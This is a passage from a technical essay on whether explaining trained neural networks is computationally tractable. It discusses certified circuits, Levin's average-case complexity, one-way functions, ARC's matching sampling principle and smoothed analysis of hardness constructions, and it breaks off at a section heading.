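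The choice can change the answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, note that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce a different circuit, and that a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water. Their remedy is to delete each example at random with some probability $p$, run an existing circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat many times. They keep a component if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that fraction, and otherwise make no decision. With high confidence, every decision then stays the same after any

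$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for instance, $r$ is 5.

Anani and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small. On images unlike those used to find them, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. In the language tasks, they had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. Many components in the ordinary circuits therefore seem to have been there because of the particular examples used. The guarantee covers only a handful of changes, and the better performance in new settings is an experimental finding. A circuit could also be stable and still be wrong.

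However, a change in the circuit need not mean that the network computes something different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model had to copy from an earlier sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a control that sampled words at their natural frequencies. Using the pruning method of Conmy and colleagues, they extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in all.

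The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were consistently larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In all models except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands left the computation intact. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

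Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected differences in both structure and function in the six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules. The main experiment could still have missed effects smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, as well as differences at individual word positions or inside a component.

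When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component the circuit uses, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

So networks trained on the copying task do have the redundancy that Adolfi and colleagues thought might make real circuits easy to find.

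## Could the training procedure itself define the distribution?

The models so far describe trained networks through statistics of their weights or formulas for their data. One could instead fix an architecture, a data set and an optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights at each step), and define a typical network as the result of training with a random seed. In the notation of the first section, $W = \mathrm{Train}(T, r)$, where the data $T$ is fixed and the seed $r$ is uniformly random, which gives a distribution over the weights $W$. This is as realistic as a model can be, but it is hard to prove anything with it.

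Average-case complexity theory is the natural framework to try, because it studies computational problems paired with distributions, including distributions specified only by a sampling procedure.

### When is a problem easy on average?

The obvious definition requires an algorithm's mean running time to be polynomial in the input length $n$. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on most inputs and $2^n$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n}$ of them. Its mean running time is about $n^2 + 1$. Some machines take the square of the time that others need, as when a Turing machine with one tape simulates one with two. On the slower machine, the mean is about

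$$n^4 + 2^{-n}\cdot(2^n)^2 = n^4 + 2^n,$$

so the same algorithm would be fast on average on one machine and exponentially slow on the other.

Levin, in *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986), founded the theory with a two-page paper that avoids this problem. In the form now in common use, his definition takes a root of the running time before averaging. If $p(x)$ is the probability of instance $x$, $|x|$ its length and $t(x)$ the running time on it, the algorithm is polynomial on average if

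$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{t(x)^{\varepsilon}}{|x|} < \infty$$

for some $\varepsilon > 0$. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ works on the fast machine and $\varepsilon = 1/4$ on the slow one, because halving $\varepsilon$ cancels the squaring.

Goldreich, in *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, gives a second reason for taking a root of the running time before averaging, and it matters for explanation tools. A circuit search may call another algorithm to test each candidate circuit. If the search is fast on average and the test always takes polynomial time, the combination should be fast on average too. If speed is judged by mean running time, it may not be, because the rare slow runs of the search can also make the longest calls to the test.

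The sum covers instances of every size, so it can be small even for a slow algorithm if large instances are rare enough. Suppose each instance of length $n$ has probability about $2^{-3n}$. There are $2^n$ of them, so an algorithm that always takes $2^n$ steps has a mean running time of about $\sum_n 2^n \cdot 2^{-3n} \cdot 2^n = 1$. Goldreich therefore considers a distribution interesting only if the probability of drawing an instance of length $n$ shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. A census of existing networks could easily fail this condition, since small networks vastly outnumber the largest ones.

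### Wrong answers without warning

The formula for average-case tractability in the first section allows an algorithm to return a wrong explanation now and then without warning. Complexity theorists call such an algorithm an error-prone heuristic. An errorless heuristic is never wrong, but it may occasionally answer "I don't know".

The lecture notes for University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, use cliques to show how different the two can be. A random graph with $n$ vertices, in which each pair has an edge with probability 1/2, almost always contains cliques of nearly $2\log_2 n$ vertices and almost never larger ones. An algorithm that decides whether the graph has a clique of a given size can therefore answer "yes" below this size and "no" above it, and be right nearly always without reading the graph.

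Proving the answer for a particular graph is much harder. Growing a clique one vertex at a time usually gives about $\log_2 n$ vertices, and no efficient errorless heuristic is known for sizes between that and $2\log_2 n$. A large clique would force a certain matrix built from the graph to have a large eigenvalue, so checking the eigenvalues can rule out cliques, but only those with at least $10\sqrt n$ vertices. For a million vertices, ignoring smaller corrections, an algorithm can find a clique of 20 vertices and rule out one of 10,000, while the true maximum is below 40.

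Similarly, an algorithm might nearly always return the smallest sufficient circuit without proving, for any particular network, that the circuit is the smallest. An errorless heuristic would make up for much of the disadvantage of using a model that can't be checked, because the user would at least know when the algorithm had failed.

*Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (Nanashima, 2023) gives evidence that error-prone heuristics can't easily be turned into errorless ones. The thesis constructs an artificial setting in which NP problems have good error-prone heuristics but not good errorless ones. Almost all known reductions between problems would still work in that setting, so showing that the conversion is always possible would take a new kind of proof.

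### Training as a sampler

Levin's theory originally covered only computable distributions, for which an efficient algorithm can add up the probabilities of all instances that come before a given one in a fixed order. Training probably doesn't give such a distribution. Finding the probability of even one set of weights would require counting the seeds that lead to it.

A distribution is samplable if an efficient randomised procedure can draw from it, and training on given data is such a procedure. Training uses random bits to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, runs for a number of steps polynomial in the size of the network, and outputs the trained network. Goldreich argues that samplable distributions are broad enough for any practical purpose, since the instances we need to solve in real life all come from efficient processes.

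Levin's main result is that a tiling problem is a hardest problem of this type. A tile is a square with a letter at each corner, and two tiles fit together if the letters along their shared side match. Given a set of permitted tiles and the beginning of the first row, the problem is to complete an $n \times n$ square. That is, if an algorithm solves this problem quickly on average for randomly chosen beginnings, then every NP problem is easy on average under every computable distribution.

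The proof translates instances of any other problem into tilings. The translation must preserve answers, as in an ordinary NP-completeness proof, but it must also avoid turning likely instances into extremely unlikely ones. Otherwise, an algorithm could do well on tilings overall and still fail on all the translated instances. Levin avoids this by compressing each instance. An instance with probability 1/1000 becomes a string of about 10 bits, and each 10-bit string also has probability of about 1/1000 under the uniform distribution. The tiling instance includes instructions for undoing the compression.

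In 1990, as Goldreich recounts, Impagliazzo and Levin extended this to samplable distributions. Their theorem covers training too. Whether a network has a sufficient circuit of bounded size on a given input is an NP problem, so if tiling were easy on average, this circuit problem would be too, for every efficient training procedure. (Finding the smallest sufficient reason lies beyond NP, so the theorem does not apply to it.)

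To prove that trained networks are hard to explain, researchers would need to translate in the opposite direction, from tilings to networks that training produces with reasonable probability. They lack such translations even for much simpler distributions. According to the University of Ottawa notes, very few problems are known to be as hard as tiling in this sense, and those involving cliques in random graphs or random logical formulas are not among them. Noam Livne proved that every natural NP problem becomes this hard under some computable distribution, but Goldreich finds these distributions somewhat unnatural. A version of Livne's result for circuits would probably concern networks that encode tilings, which are no closer to real networks than the clique networks of the first section.

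Another way to prove average-case hardness is to convert a worst-case instance into a random one. In the discrete logarithm problem, an algorithm receives a number $h$ and must find the exponent $y$ for which $g^y = h$ in a certain finite group. Multiplying $h$ by $g^r$ for a random $r$ gives a uniformly random element of the group, and subtracting $r$ from its exponent gives $y$. An algorithm that solves only 1% of instances can therefore solve any instance by trying about 500 random values of $r$. Daniely and Vardi similarly transformed a network's inputs to give it random first-layer weights. For trained networks, one would have to make an arbitrary network look as if training had produced it, and there is no obvious way to do that.

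### An efficient procedure that produces unexplainable networks

Efficient sampling doesn't guarantee that instances are easy. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Computer systems use such functions to check passwords without storing them. The system stores $y = f(z)$ instead of the password $z$, then applies $f$ to what the user types and checks whether the result is $y$.

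A procedure can draw a random password $z$, compute $y = f(z)$ for a one-way function $f$, and write down a network that outputs 1 on input $x$ exactly when $f(x) = y$. This takes polynomial time because a multi-layer perceptron can simulate any Boolean circuit. The network almost certainly outputs 0 when every input feature is 0. If someone asks which features would have to change for the output to be 1, any correct answer reveals a string that $f$ maps to $y$, so an algorithm that usually answered correctly would break $f$.

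A proof that contrastive explanations are tractable for every efficient sampler of networks would therefore rule out one-way functions and, with them, most of cryptography. Ordinary training would not find the password network from random examples, since nearly every example has the label 0 and a network that always outputs 0 fits them. But a proof that explaining trained networks is tractable must use some property that distinguishes gradient descent from the password procedure, and describing training as a sampler doesn't provide one.

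One-way functions may also turn out not to exist. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five hypothetical worlds, each consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. In one of them, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. The hardness theorems about circuits on a single input would still be true there, but they would be almost irrelevant, because an efficient algorithm would find small sufficient circuits for nearly all networks from any efficient training procedure. Nobody has proved that we do not live in Heuristica, although Nanashima notes that people who use public-key encryption implicitly assume we do not.

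### A training recipe covers only one size

Average-case theory needs a distribution for every size $n$, but a training recipe usually describes a network of one size. Extending the recipe to all sizes means deciding how the depth, the step size, the number of examples and the length of training should scale with $n$. Developers revise these choices as their models get larger. Two scaling rules could agree on every network trained so far and still lead to different answers about whether explanation is tractable as $n$ goes to infinity.

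The data set must also grow, and there is no formula for generating more natural data. A theorem covering every possible data source would not need one, but it would also have to cover the camera configurations from the first section, whose labels can come from a graph with a hard vertex-cover problem.

### Does a preference for simple functions help?

Training might differ from the password procedure by favouring simple functions. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that networks are strongly biased towards simplicity before training begins. There are $2^{128}$ functions from seven binary features to a binary output, yet networks with random weights repeatedly compute the same few very simple ones, such as a constant output. Mingard and colleagues later compared small trained networks with random networks that happened to fit the same data. Both computed much the same functions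 with similar probabilities, which suggests that training largely inherits the bias. If so, trained networks might be easy to explain because the functions they compute are simple.

Whether this follows depends on what "simple" means. By one definition, a string $x$ is simple if it has low Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The universal distribution formalizes a preference for simplicity by giving each string a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$. In 1992, Li and Vitányi proved that under this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor. The survey *Average-Case Complexity*, by Bogdanov and Trevisan, also covers a distribution for which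 the two are equivalent.

The proof is short.

1. Take any algorithm $A$ that always finishes, and let $x_n$ be the first input of length $n$ on which it runs longest.
2. A short program can find $x_n$. It runs $A$ on every input of length $n$, times each run, and prints the first input with the longest time.
3. Apart from the number $n$, this program consists of the code of $A$ and a few extra lines. Its length is some constant $c$, however large $n$ is.
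4. Among inputs of length $n$, the universal distribution therefore gives $x_n$ a probability of at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is about $2^{-c}$.
5. The average running time on inputs of length $n$ is then at least $\delta$ times the longest.

The argument also works for mistakes, because the first instance on which $A$ is wrong also has a short description. If the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, $A$ must be right on every instance once $n$ is large enough. In the camera building example, "the first graph with $n$ vertices on which this search takes longest" is a short description of a hard vertex-cover network. A preference for short descriptions can therefore make hard cases much more likely than they would be if all instances were equally likely.

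This doesn't show that trained networks are hard to explain, for two reasons. First, if the code of $A$ is 1,000 bits long, $\delta$ is at most about $2^{-1000}$, so an algorithm that fails with probability $1/n$ is not forced to be perfect until $n$ exceeds $2^{1000}$. Second, the program in step 2 tries all $2^n$ inputs, which no training procedure could do. The experiments on networks also used practical stand-ins for simplicity, such as how well a standard compression method shortens the list of a function's outputs, because no algorithm can compute $K$.

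Limiting the programs to polynomial time makes the comparison with training fairer, and the short proof then fails because the search for the worst instance takes too long. One can sample from a time-limited version of the distribution by picking a random program, with shorter programs more likely, and running it on random bits for the permitted time. With a suitable time limit, the chance of picking the password procedure is fixed, whatever the size of the network. So if one-way functions exist, contrastive explanation is still hard on a constant fraction of the networks this distribution produces.

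It would help if trained networks were simple in a narrower sense, depending on only a few features. Suppose a network has binary features and its output depends on only 10 unknown ones. Flipping a relevant feature changes the output on at least 1 in 512 inputs, so flipping each feature on 5,000 random inputs will almost certainly identify all 10. An algorithm can then find the smallest sufficient reason by checking all 1,024 subsets of those features against all 1,024 of their settings. But an image classifier may depend to some extent on every pixel, and the evidence for a general bias towards simple functions doesn't show that trained networks depend on only a few features.

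### Letting the explainer watch the training

All these obstacles apply to an explainer that has only the finished weights. The password example is hard only because of this restriction, since the procedure that built the network had the password. ARC, which developed the estimator for random networks, proposes giving the explainer the full record of training.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the idea as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let a seed $s$ determine a training run, with weights $W = \mathrm{Train}(s)$. A second algorithm runs alongside, sees the same seed and produces advice $\pi = \mathrm{Explain}(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of the training time. An estimator $G$ receives the weights and the advice, along with a randomly chosen context $c$, and estimates the network's average output over the remaining part $x$ of the input. It may use about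 as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\Big[\big(G(W,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_W(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_W(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every training procedure a matching explainer, that together achieve this error. The context prevents the explainer from writing the final answer into the advice. The average over $s$ is an average over the weight distribution that this section began with, and it requires no formula for the weights.

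Sampling would satisfy the inequality trivially, so ARC also requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Its estimate must be derived from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the structure gives no reason to estimate an average other than 0, and the estimator then computes an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs out of $2^n$. It must estimate the average as $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would give 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or refute in general, although researchers can test particular estimators.

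The intuition is that any surprising average has a reason that can be communicated. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a Boolean circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps several gates share an input, in which case the advice can identify the shared input and correct the calculation. Or perhaps the output depends only on the first 10 input bits and happens to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice then only has to name those 10 bits, and the estimator can check the settings itself.

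Wu and colleagues give a bolder version, in which a mechanistic method with access to the training run can match any estimation method. If this holds, such a method could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies.

Watching the training solves the password example because the explainer can copy the password into its advice, but it doesn't solve every hard case. A procedure could draw a random graph and write down its vertex-cover network without computing the smallest cover, and the record of training would contain nothing that helps to find it. Goldreich draws a related distinction between cryptography, which needs problems that someone can generate together with their solutions, and average-case complexity, which doesn't. The conjecture is only about averages, so even if it is true,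 smallest circuits and smallest sufficient reasons could remain hard to find.

The advice is also not meant for people to read, and ARC expects it to be up to about as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. The estimator doesn't have to check the advice, because the conjecture already requires its estimates to be accurate on average over training runs. If a training procedure tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output was unusually high by chance, an explainer that had watched the training could report this but could not give a short proof of it. ARC considered a version in which the estimator verifies the advice, but that version would multiply the permitted running time by the number of weights, allowing the estimator to run a billion times as long for a network with a billion weights.

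ARC's case for watching the training, instead of studying only the finished weights, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to note each new piece of structure as training adds it.

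### Separating structure from randomness

An explainer that observes training still needs a format for recording its observations. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected because it improves performance, and a random part. They borrow the idea from number theory, where mathematicians analyse the primes in a similar way, and leave the details to future work.

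Thamm and colleagues found that the weight matrices they measured were mostly random, which offers some support for dividing trained weights into a random part and a learned part. They had to subtract the starting weights to see the learned part clearly, and a record of training would always include those weights. Heavy-tailed spectra, however, have no natural point at which to separate the two parts. The random part also influences the learned part, because each training step depends on all the current weights, so an estimator that assumed the two were independent could be systematically wrong.

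ARC hopes to define structure through compression, using a relative of Kolmogorov complexity called sophistication. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a random member. A million coin flips have high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because "a million random bits" captures everything important about them. For a trained network, the set would give ARC the structured weight distribution it is looking for, so a method that works for typical members of the set would also work for that network.

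Running time complicates this. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a seed. But rebuilding the network from that description requires repeating the whole training run. ARC currently guesses that useful advice would be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. In ARC's 2025 version, the advice is a shorter program that rebuilds the network in time proportional to its size, and a single estimator handles everything that cannot be compressed further. Whether an explainer could find such a program during training remains open.

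The most advanced attempt to handle trained weights is ARC's work on networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent sets only the second layer's. Because cumulant propagation is unreliable on trained weights, ARC describes the network by the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it. ARC believes an explainer can learn these coefficients during training. The network's average output is then an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. As of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on approximating this sum efficiently but had not finished.

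Realistic inputs are a further problem because the conjecture assumes that inputs are easy to generate. ARC is willing to learn about the input distribution from examples because nobody has optimised nature to mislead an observer, whereas training may have optimised the network to do so. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Using the examples to infer the mean and then calculating the network's average output is more accurate than averaging its outputs on those examples. ARC has spent very little time on anything closer to real data.

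In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance.

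## Do small random changes to the weights remove the hard cases?

A hardness proof needs networks with carefully chosen weights. If small random changes turned almost all of these networks into easy ones, researchers might not need to know the distribution of trained networks, only that trained weights contain a little randomness. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise by adding small random noise to the worst instance and judging an algorithm on the result.

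### How noise explained the simplex method

Researchers invented smoothed analysis for linear programming, where the task is to maximise a linear function of $d$ variables subject to $n$ linear constraints. The points that satisfy the constraints form a solid with flat faces, and the simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner, improving the solution until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size. But for almost every rule for choosing the next corner, researchers have constructed linear programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

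In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on random linear programs. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, found this unconvincing because real linear programs look nothing like random ones. They quote Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with a typical one. In their alternative, an adversary picks any instance $x$, chance adds noise, and the algorithm's smoothed complexity is

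$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_g\big[T(x + \sigma\|x\|\,g)\big],$$

where $T$ is the running time, $g$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $\|x\|$ measures the size of the entries of $x$. Scaling the noise by $\|x\|$ stops the adversary from drowning it out with huge numbers. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if this quantity is polynomial in the size of the instance and in $1/\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to 0, the measure approaches worst-case complexity, and when $\sigma$ is very large, it becomes average-case complexity. A later survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describes it as the highest peak in a plot of the running time after a slight blur.

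Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method runs in smoothed polynomial time, though their bound was of order $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered the bound to order $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}(\log n)^{7/4}$ steps. Making the noise $\sigma$ 100 times smaller multiplies the first bound by $10^{60}$ and the second by only 10. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method's step count can grow much more slowly as $\sigma$ shrinks.

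A similar theorem about explanation would apply to networks of every size and need no formula for trained weights, natural data or the outcome of training. A developer could make the theorem's assumption true by adding noise to a network's weights and deploying the noisy version. But the noise would have to remove the difficulty near every network, including ones that training would never produce.

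### Adding noise to the camera network

The vertex-cover network from the first section is a good test. Its hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_i - x_j)$, add up to 0 for every safe configuration and to at least 1 for every unsafe one, and the output threshold is 1/2. An output therefore changes only if the sum moves by at least 1/2.

Suppose there are $n$ cameras and $m$ corridors. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every hidden unit's bias and $n$ weights, including the weights that were 0. In the unit for corridor $e$, the noise changes the total input by $g_{e0} + g_{e1}x_1 + \dots + g_{en}x_n$. Each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so the change is at most the sum of the sizes of these noise terms, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The sum over all hidden units therefore changes by at most

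$$\sum_{e}\sum_{i=0}^{n}|g_{ei}| \approx 0.8\,\sigma(n+1)m,$$

because the average size of a Gaussian number is about $0.8\sigma$. The left-hand side does not depend on $x$, so the bound holds for all $2^n$ configurations at once.

With 100 cameras and 200 corridors, there are 20,200 noise terms, and the bound is about $16{,}100\,\sigma$. Noise on the output weights adds about 1% to the bound. If $\sigma$ is at most $3\times 10^{-5}$, the sum almost certainly moves by less than 1/2, so the noisy network computes the same function as the original. The smallest sufficient reason at the all-ones input is then still the smallest vertex cover.

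Now suppose that some algorithm finds smallest sufficient reasons in smoothed polynomial time. It would also solve vertex cover:

1. Write down the camera network for the given graph.
2. Set $\sigma = 1/(4nm)$ and add the noise.
3. Check that the sizes of all the noise terms add up to well under 1/2. If they don't, draw new noise.
4. Run the algorithm on the noisy network and read off the smallest cover.

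Since $1/\sigma$ is $4nm$, the expected running time is polynomial in the size of the graph. The answer is always correct, because step 3 guarantees that the noise did not change the function. Every problem in NP would then have a randomised algorithm that is always correct and runs in expected polynomial time. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems ZPP, and few believe it contains all of NP.

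This argument is about one construction, and small changes can make that construction more tolerant of noise. The original network tolerates so little noise because the unit for a corridor with one working camera has a total input of exactly 0, so the slightest noise can switch it on. An adversary can avoid this by lowering each hidden bias from 1 to 1/2 and the output threshold from 1/2 to 1/4. The function stays the same, but a unit that should be off now has a total input of -1/2 or less. Small noise no longer switches it on, and errors from different corridors no longer add up. The modified network tolerates noise of about 0.003, a hundred times as much as before.

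The argument should also carry over to other hardness proofs. Barceló and colleagues build their hard networks from ReLU gates that imitate logical operations and have small whole numbers as weights. If the number of layers is fixed, noise that shrinks like one over a suitable polynomial leaves the networks' functions unchanged. The argument also works for the clique network behind the result on sufficient circuits, once the adversary moves its output threshold by 1/2 so that no circuit's value equals the threshold. Small enough noise then leaves the output of every possible circuit unchanged.

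Larger noise may remove the difficulty, but it also damages the network. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and all 100 cameras working, the noise in each hidden unit's total input has a typical size of 1, as large as the signal. The 200 units of the original network then add up to about 17 on average, far above the threshold of 1/2, so the network classifies a fully working building as unsafe. The modified network makes the same mistake. This output might be easy to explain, but the explanation would be about the noise. Similarly, Bach and Huiberts say that a constraint in a linear program contains more noise than structure once $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, which is also 0.1 for 100 variables.

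Between these levels, the noise changes the output on only some configurations. The calculation doesn't show whether explanation is easy in that range. One changed output can invalidate a sufficient reason, so the smallest sufficient reason could change even if the network still classified most configurations correctly.

Adding noise to the data point instead of the weights leads to the same dilemma. If each working camera breaks with probability 1%, a building with 200 corridors has on average 0.02 corridors with both cameras broken, so the output usually stays at 1. The smallest sufficient reason is the smallest vertex cover that uses only working cameras, which is still hard to find in general. If each camera breaks with probability 20%, about eight corridors have both cameras broken, and the output is almost always 0. Any two broken cameras on the same corridor explain that output. This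 explanation is easy to find, but it doesn't explain why the original building was safe.

### Which hard problems does noise make easy?

Some NP-hard problems are hard only when their numbers have many digits. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. If the weights are whole numbers, an algorithm can solve this by tabulating the best value for every total weight up to the limit. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000, the table has about 100,000 entries, but with a 50-digit limit it would be impossibly large. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their number of digits.

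Beier and Vöcking, in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization* (2004), studied a large class of optimisation problems in which each of $n$ variables is set to 0 or 1, subject to constraints. They proved that such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity, meaning that noise makes it easy, if and only if a randomised algorithm solves it in expected pseudo-polynomial time. The noise affects the coefficients of the linear objective, of some linear constraints, or both, but leaves everything else as the adversary chose it. In a route-planning problem, for example, noise can change the lengths of roads but cannot add a road to the map. Roughgarden discusses the result in his lecture notes *Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms* (2017).

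Noise helps because it usually separates the best solution from the second best. Suppose the noise added to the objective's coefficients is spread evenly over an interval of width $1/\phi$. Beier and Vöcking's bound implies that the gap between the two best solutions is at least $\varepsilon/(2\phi n)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For 100 variables and an interval of width 0.01, the gap is at least $5\times10^{-7}$ with 99% probability. An algorithm can then round every coefficient to about 28 binary digits without changing the best solution, and a pseudo-polynomial method can handle numbers of that size. A similar but harder argument covers noise in the constraints.

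Noise doesn't help with strongly NP-hard problems, which are hard even when all their numbers are small. Their difficulty comes from how the parts of an instance fit together, and sufficiently small noise doesn't change that. Vertex cover is one of these problems. If each camera had a slightly random cost, one of the three shortest explanations for the row of four cameras would become the cheapest, but finding the cheapest explanation on large graphs would still be hard.

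The theorem does not cover multi-layer networks, because their weights affect the output through layers of ReLU units rather than through a fixed list of linear constraints. But it gives a reason to check whether a given hardness result depends on numbers with many digits. For example, Barceló and colleagues show that when the weights are small whole numbers, counting the completions of a partial input that give output 1 becomes tractable for perceptrons but stays #P-complete for multi-layer perceptrons.

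Noise does seem to remove the hard cases in at least one explanation problem, that of finding the fewest changes that flip a perceptron's output when a second perceptron classifies inputs as realistic or not. The hardness proof by Amir and colleagues starts from the subset-sum problem, so it relies on numbers with many digits. The problem also amounts to choosing a set of features subject to two linear constraints, which an algorithm like the one for knapsack can do in pseudo-polynomial time. Beier and Vöcking's theorem then implies that the problem has polynomial smoothed complexity if noise affects the weights of both perceptrons. Neither perceptron has a hidden layer, however, so this doesn't help with multi-layer networks.

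A problem that fails this test may still be easy on typical instances. Beier and Vöcking note that a strongly NP-hard problem such as the travelling salesman problem could be easy on average when all distances are random. Smoothed analysis must also cover instances close to the adversary's worst choice. For the same reason, the argument about camera networks does not show how often training produces such networks.

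### Noise on the weights and noise on the inputs

Researchers have proved theorems about noisy weights in multi-layer networks, but for learning rather than explanation. In the smoothed version of the learning problem, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise then changes all its weights and biases. As in the results on random weights, the learner sees only examples of the network's inputs and outputs.

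Small random changes to the weights make learning tractable for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Awasthi and colleagues published an efficient learning algorithm for these networks in 2021. It works unless the hidden neurons' weight vectors are nearly linearly dependent, and the random changes almost always prevent that.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, proved that, if a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, this success does not extend to networks with one more layer. The generator starts from $n$ secret random bits and computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to a few of them, whose positions are public. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a long list of output bits from coin flips.

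Daniely and colleagues build the secret bits into a network's weights. An input encodes a choice of positions, and the network's output reveals the result of applying the rule to the secret bits at those positions. A learner that predicted the network well on new inputs could predict further outputs of the generator. Nobody can predict coin flips, so the learner could distinguish the generator's outputs from coin flips.

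The noise also changes the weights that store the secret, so the proof has to show that the network still works. Daniely and colleagues do this with the same kind of safety margin as in the modified camera network. Each neuron in the relevant layer receives a total input of at most -1 if it should be off, and when the layer has to signal, at least one neuron receives 2 or more. They choose noise small enough to change each total by at most 1/2, so the layer still sends the same signals. Gaussian inputs sometimes fall too close to the threshold between an encoded 0 and an encoded 1, so another part of the network detects these cases and sets the output to 0.

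They also proved hardness for a single hidden layer with noise on both the weights and the inputs, if the inputs were mostly 1s with occasional 0s before the noise was added. So the positive result for one hidden layer depends on the type of input as well as on the noise. These results show that a network can be built so that it still computes a hard function after noise is added. They don't show that such networks are hard to explain, because an explainer can see the weights that contain the secret.

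Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, obtained a positive result by using noise differently. Normally, the learner's error must come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best classifier in some class $\mathcal F$. In their version, it has to come within $\varepsilon$ of

$$\mathrm{opt}_\sigma = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\ne y\big]\Big],$$

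which is the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves when Gaussian noise $\sigma z$ shifts its inputs. The learner still receives the original data. A classifier that depends on fine details of the input makes many errors once noise blurs them, so the learner no longer has to match its performance on the original data.

Each classifier in the class must depend on at most $k$ directions in the input, and its decision boundary must not be too convoluted. If the inputs also have length at most 1, the number of examples needed is $k$ raised to a power that is polynomial in $1/\sigma$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\Gamma$, a measure of the boundary's area. Even if that power grew only in proportion to $1/\sigma$, halving the noise would square the number of examples. The algorithm is efficient for fixed $\sigma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\Gamma$, but it does not meet Spielman and Teng's standard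 of running in time polynomial in $1/\sigma$.

Daniely and colleagues require the learner to match the noisy network, which still computes a function that is hard to learn. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead use noise to lower the standard the learner has to meet. A similar approach to explanation would use a more lenient definition, under which an explanation doesn't have to account for behaviour that small changes to the input would erase. But not every lenient definition makes explanation tractable, since the $\delta$-relevant sets of Wäldchen and colleagues tolerate some exceptions and are still hard to find.

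### Does training resemble added noise?

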